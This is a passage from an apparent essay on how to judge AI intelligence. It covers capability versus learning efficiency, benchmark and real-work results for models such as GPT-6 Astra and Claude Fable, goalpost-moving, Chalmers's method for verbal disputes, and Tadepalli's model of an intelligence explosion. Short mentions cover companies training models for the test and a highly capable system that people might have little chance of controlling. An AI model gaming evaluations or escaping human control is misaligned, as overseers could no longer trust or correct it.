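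The word count uses Patel's estimate of 2,000 words an hour, and the last row assumes a salary of $100,000. Few people settle a long-open problem in a week. But the cost of a finished task is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If the model succeeded once in ten attempts, each solution would cost up to $20,000, or ten weeks of the mathematician's pay. On unfamiliar video games, by contrast, running the model costs at least 16 times as much as paying a person to play.

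Breadth is the hardest row to fill in. Lee splits Epoch AI's capability scale by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics and scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The six-point gap between its two scores is less than a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the model looks fairly even on benchmarks.

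AI looks less impressive at ordinary work. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 shared the lead with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November, including newer versions of both, met the standard for an employee. Hong and colleagues think benchmarks don't show this partly because benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and partly because companies sometimes train models for the test.

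The mathematician would probably fail at graphic design too, but could take a course and be decent at it within a year. The model may well have more breadth if that means what each can do today, but the mathematician probably has more if it means what each could learn to do.

### The standards behind public claims

People seldom say which standard they are using when they make claims about AI's intelligence. Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, yet Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence and describes current AI as "worse than humans at almost everything". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Patel is judging AI against all the work in the economy, of which well-defined programming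 is a tiny part. Mollick had given the model a series of ambitious projects, including original academic research. The two may agree about nearly everything these models can do and still describe their intelligence differently.

Gautam Mukunda's September column, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, is mostly about what intelligence can achieve, though its title suggests that AI is less intelligent than people think. Mukunda accepts that AI has changed mathematics, coding and weather forecasting, which all offer plenty of data and quick, clear feedback. Curing cancer, by contrast, requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which gathered famous physicists at Los Alamos but spent only 4% of its budget there and 80% on plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

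We don't consider the Los Alamos physicists less intelligent for needing uranium. Similarly, an AI system could be extremely intelligent and still need years of trials to cure cancer. Mukunda is measuring power over the world, and he could be right about that even if AI is smarter than everyone at Los Alamos.

Brock, who objects to treating intelligence as an amount, compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. The ranking is sound, but the steps aren't equal. This is a good argument against saying that a model is twice as smart as a person, but not against saying that it is smarter, which requires only a ranking.

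Brock also criticises definitions based on money. According to documents reported by The Information, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Brock argues that a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation drives down her rates. Likewise, if electricity prices doubled, GPT-6 Astra would do worse on the cost row in the table without becoming less intelligent.

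*Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, by Deni Ellis Béchard in Scientific American, uses a capability standard. Béchard quotes a friend who thinks AI already has humanlike intelligence, because most people in 1995 would have said so if they had seen today's AI. Béchard partly agrees but thinks something is missing, since being human also involves having a body. He adds that AI's abilities seem uneven only because we have made ourselves the standard. Human abilities are uneven too, because people reason flexibly but their skulls limit how much they can remember.

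### When is it fair to move the goalposts?

Béchard's friend made much the same complaint as Aaronson, that people replace each test as soon as AI passes it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that once a machine has an ability, people downgrade that ability to something mechanical so that humans can stay special. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) repeats a quip attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

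Whether a revision is fair depends on what people learned when the machine passed. Passing a test is good evidence of intelligence only if an unintelligent system would probably fail. Suppose that in 1980 you gave a generally intelligent machine a 90% chance of beating the world chess champion, and a machine without general intelligence a 1% chance. A win would have been strong evidence of general intelligence, because a machine that had it was 90 times as likely to win. Then engineers build Deep Blue, which wins but can't do anything except play chess. You now give the unintelligent machine a 90% chance too, so a win is no longer evidence of general intelligence. This revision is fair because anyone can confirm that Deep Blue can't do anything else.

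A critic who revises a test of intelligence after a machine passes it is making an excuse if the only evidence that an unintelligent system could pass is that this machine did. The critic is then assuming that the machine is unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

The revision may also affect how we should judge people. Someone who stops trusting the bar exam as a test for machines, because machines can memorise law books, can reasonably keep trusting it as a test for people. But someone who decides that proving great theorems never took much intelligence should be willing to lower their estimate of great mathematicians' intelligence.

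Critics who keep changing their minds about which tasks require intelligence shouldn't be very confident about the next task, even if they had good reasons for each change. Suppose someone says that no machine could win at chess without real intelligence, then says the same about conversation, then about a Millennium Prize problem, and takes back each claim after a machine succeeds. The retractions show that this person is bad at predicting which tasks require intelligence.

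A company can also choose an easy definition of AGI so that it can announce it has reached it. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that an expert panel must verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Scientific American points out that it is unclear how the panel would decide. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but doesn't say how to count that work. If the panel published its list of tasks before testing a model, it would find it harder to loosen or tighten the definition afterwards.

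### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is a single standard for judging intelligence, and they reject the idea of a single line from narrow AI through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but think there are too many possible goals and environments to combine performance across them into one score without making arbitrary choices.

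In an invented example, a model scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in office work, and a person scores 60 and 90. If the two subjects count equally, the person wins by 75 to 67.5. If mathematics counts for 60% of the total, the model wins by 73 to 72, and neither weighting is obviously wrong.

They call the human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and the pattern they expect from AI "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence combines abilities far beyond ours with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes in the same subject. For example, programs that identify objects in photographs are usually reliable, but altering a picture in ways no person would notice can make them badly wrong. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, although critics had taken such mistakes as proof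 that the programs understood nothing.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that neither a bizarre failure nor a brilliant success on one task shows whether an AI system has general intelligence. After all, people make ridiculous mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. A model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be a bad lawyer or miscount the letters in a word.

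This is right about single tests, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. If one system beats another at every task, it ranks higher however we weight the tasks. Patel says GPT-6 can do basically everything far better than GPT-3, so we can call it more intelligent without an arbitrary choice of weights. GPT-6 and a person are each better at many tasks, so their ranking depends on the weights. A strange failure can also matter a great deal in practice, whatever it implies about intelligence. A hospital, for example, needs to know that its scanner software sometimes makes absurd mistakes.

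### Banning the word

If the ranking depends on arbitrary weights, the argument may be only about a word. *Verbal disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2011), offers a way to find out. It begins with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel were, so they can disagree only about what "go round" means.

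In Chalmers's method of elimination, the two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree about that was part of their original argument. If they find one, the argument was at least partly about something real; otherwise, it was probably about the word. The exception is a concept so basic that no other words can express it, so someone who can't restate their view may still have a point.

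The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Taboo Your Words*, recommends a similar ban and extends it to synonyms. Two people who argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound in an empty forest may find that one means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience of hearing, and then they no longer disagree. Changing the vocabulary won't settle a disagreement about whether Socrates will die after drinking hemlock. A shared word can also hide a disagreement. Yudkowsky imagines a group of futurists who all predict "Artificial Intelligence" within thirty years, but who would find that they expected different things if they couldn't use the term.

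Suppose Nadia says that GPT-6 Astra is smarter than any mathematician, and Owen says it isn't smart at all and has just trained on everything. They then try to restate their views without the words "smart", "intelligent", "clever", "genius" or "understand". Nadia says that the model can solve more open problems in a month than any mathematician. Owen says that it needed tens of thousands of times as much text as a mathematician does. Each accepts the other's claim. If neither has anything to add, they disagreed only about what "smart" means.

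But Owen also predicts that the model would be useless in its first month at an engineering firm that had never published its methods. Nadia expects it to do fine once it has read the firm's manuals. Neither prediction contains a banned word, and a trial could prove one of them wrong.

Chalmers's test also requires this to have been part of the original argument. We can check this by asking what Owen would say if the model mastered the job in a day. If he would admit that it was smart, he and Nadia were arguing about learning. If he would repeat that it had trained on everything, the prediction was a side issue, and by "smart" he means something about how a system got its skills.

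Chalmers also suggests numbering the meanings, so that intelligence₁ is capability and intelligence₂ is sample efficiency. Nadia and Owen can agree that GPT-6 Astra has a lot of intelligence₁. They can then argue about whether running a company also requires intelligence₂, which is a better question than which of the two should be called intelligence.

Chalmers points out that the word itself matters in some cases, such as laws and contracts, because people's rights can depend on what a term covers. If Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed about whether a model was AGI, giving each meaning of "AGI" its own number wouldn't settle the dispute, because the answer affects Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology.

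### What people still disagree about

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will learn new jobs from little experience. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects limitations such as its need for so much data to "melt away" soon afterwards. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, an online video game shop, by next year.

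A related question is whether success in mathematics will carry over to fields where answers are hard to check. Mukunda expects intelligence to be worth less in such fields. Patel points out that AI methods have often spread well beyond their first use. Researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, for translation, but it also proved good at generating images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for many other things.

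The researcher Cindy Wu, whom Patel was answering, thinks the difficult part is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat. The Epoch AI tasks offer some evidence for both sides. The score of 65% shows that a lot has carried over to work that people have to judge. But models that can solve famous open problems still don't do this work as well as an ordinary employee.

Cost is the easiest of these disagreements to settle, but list prices alone don't settle it. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut its prices by 20% with Fable 5.2, to $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in tests by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, the model wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median competitor,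 and each task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 on average. That is about $35 an hour, which is much less than most experts charge but expensive for answering a simple question.

#### Patel's three tests

In his reply to Wu, Patel proposed three measures of progress that don't depend on how a system works:

- how fast it masters a video game it has never seen
- how fast it could work out general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, after training only on texts up to 1700
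- how many open mathematics problems it can solve

Patel's video game test measures efficiency. It is stricter than Erdil's forecast, since a system that beat a game after 10,000 hours of practice would fulfil the forecast but do terribly on the test. Counting solved open problems measures capability, but the count has to account for difficulty, because otherwise a hundred minor puzzles would outweigh the Riemann hypothesis.

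The relativity test combines the two standards by limiting the data and requiring a great discovery. It also avoids the decades it can take to confirm a new theory, because physicists already know the answer. But it is extraordinarily hard, because although a system limited to what was known in 1700 would have Isaac Newton's laws, it would have to invent the geometry of curved space that Einstein used, which Bernhard Riemann didn't develop until 1854. It would also have to do without the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers didn't report until 1859.

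People took 215 years to get from what was known in 1700 to general relativity, so an AI system that failed to do so might still be smarter than any person. A cut-off of 1910 would allow a fairer comparison with Einstein. With either cut-off, the training text would need very careful checking, because one modern footnote in an old book could reveal the answer.

### Which standard suits which purpose?

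Someone worried about danger should measure capability, as CeSIA recommends, and especially a system's greatest strengths. The head of the Alignment Research Center, interviewed in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people little chance of controlling it. Its weaknesses would be little comfort, since a program that can't edit a video may still be able to break into a bank. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman could be caught off guard.

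An employer should look at the cost of a finished task, including the cost of checking the work. Suppose each attempt costs $27, checking it costs $20, and 65% of attempts are good enough. Each success then costs $47 divided by 0.65, or about $72. A person who charged $60 and always got it right would be cheaper. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think the price of Fable 5.2 is already too high for many tasks. If the job is likely to change, the employer should also test how quickly the model learns from corrections.

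Scientists who want to understand minds have the best reason to study how a system learned. In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and suggests adapting methods that psychologists use to study babies and animals. Babies can't explain how they solved a problem, so psychologists vary the problem and watch how the babies' responses change. Training data matters in this kind of study because a child who learns a word from three examples and a model that learns it from a million may use different processes, even if both then use the word correctly.

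#### Forecasting an intelligence explosion

Forecasting may require more than one measure. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI that improves AI research could keep speeding up its own progress without more chips or human researchers. The paper separates capability from efficiency but defines both unusually. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much useful work AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

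A model that starts writing better code at the same cost has therefore become more efficient, not more capable. This efficiency is also unrelated to how much data or computation the model's training took, so the paper's efficiency results neither support nor undermine the efficiency view of intelligence.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both kinds of progress, because research involves many different tasks and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little on another. Under the paper's central assumptions, if AI could do half the tasks and a company could run unlimited copies of it, research output would be at most about six times what the human researchers could produce alone, because the people doing the remaining tasks would hold up the rest. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. But if AI could do every task and the company had only enough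 chips to match the work of its human staff, output could at most double.

Tadepalli estimates how fast capability is growing from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models complete half the time, where a task's length is how long it takes a person. He estimates that each doubling of this length lets AI take over about 60% of the AI research work that only people could do before.

An explosion then happens only if AI's efficiency and the limit that human-only tasks place on output both more than double each time the total research done so far doubles. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles 1.07 times and the limit 3.45 times, so efficiency only just passes. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations with varied assumptions, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

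Tadepalli separates capability from efficiency because he doesn't believe that any number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. But within a single task in his model, enough adequate work can still replace outstanding work. That is reasonable for fixing bugs but doubtful for inventing a new kind of network. If a thousand adequate attempts can't replace one brilliant idea, forecasters also have to consider how good AI's best work is, which neither of his measures captures separately.
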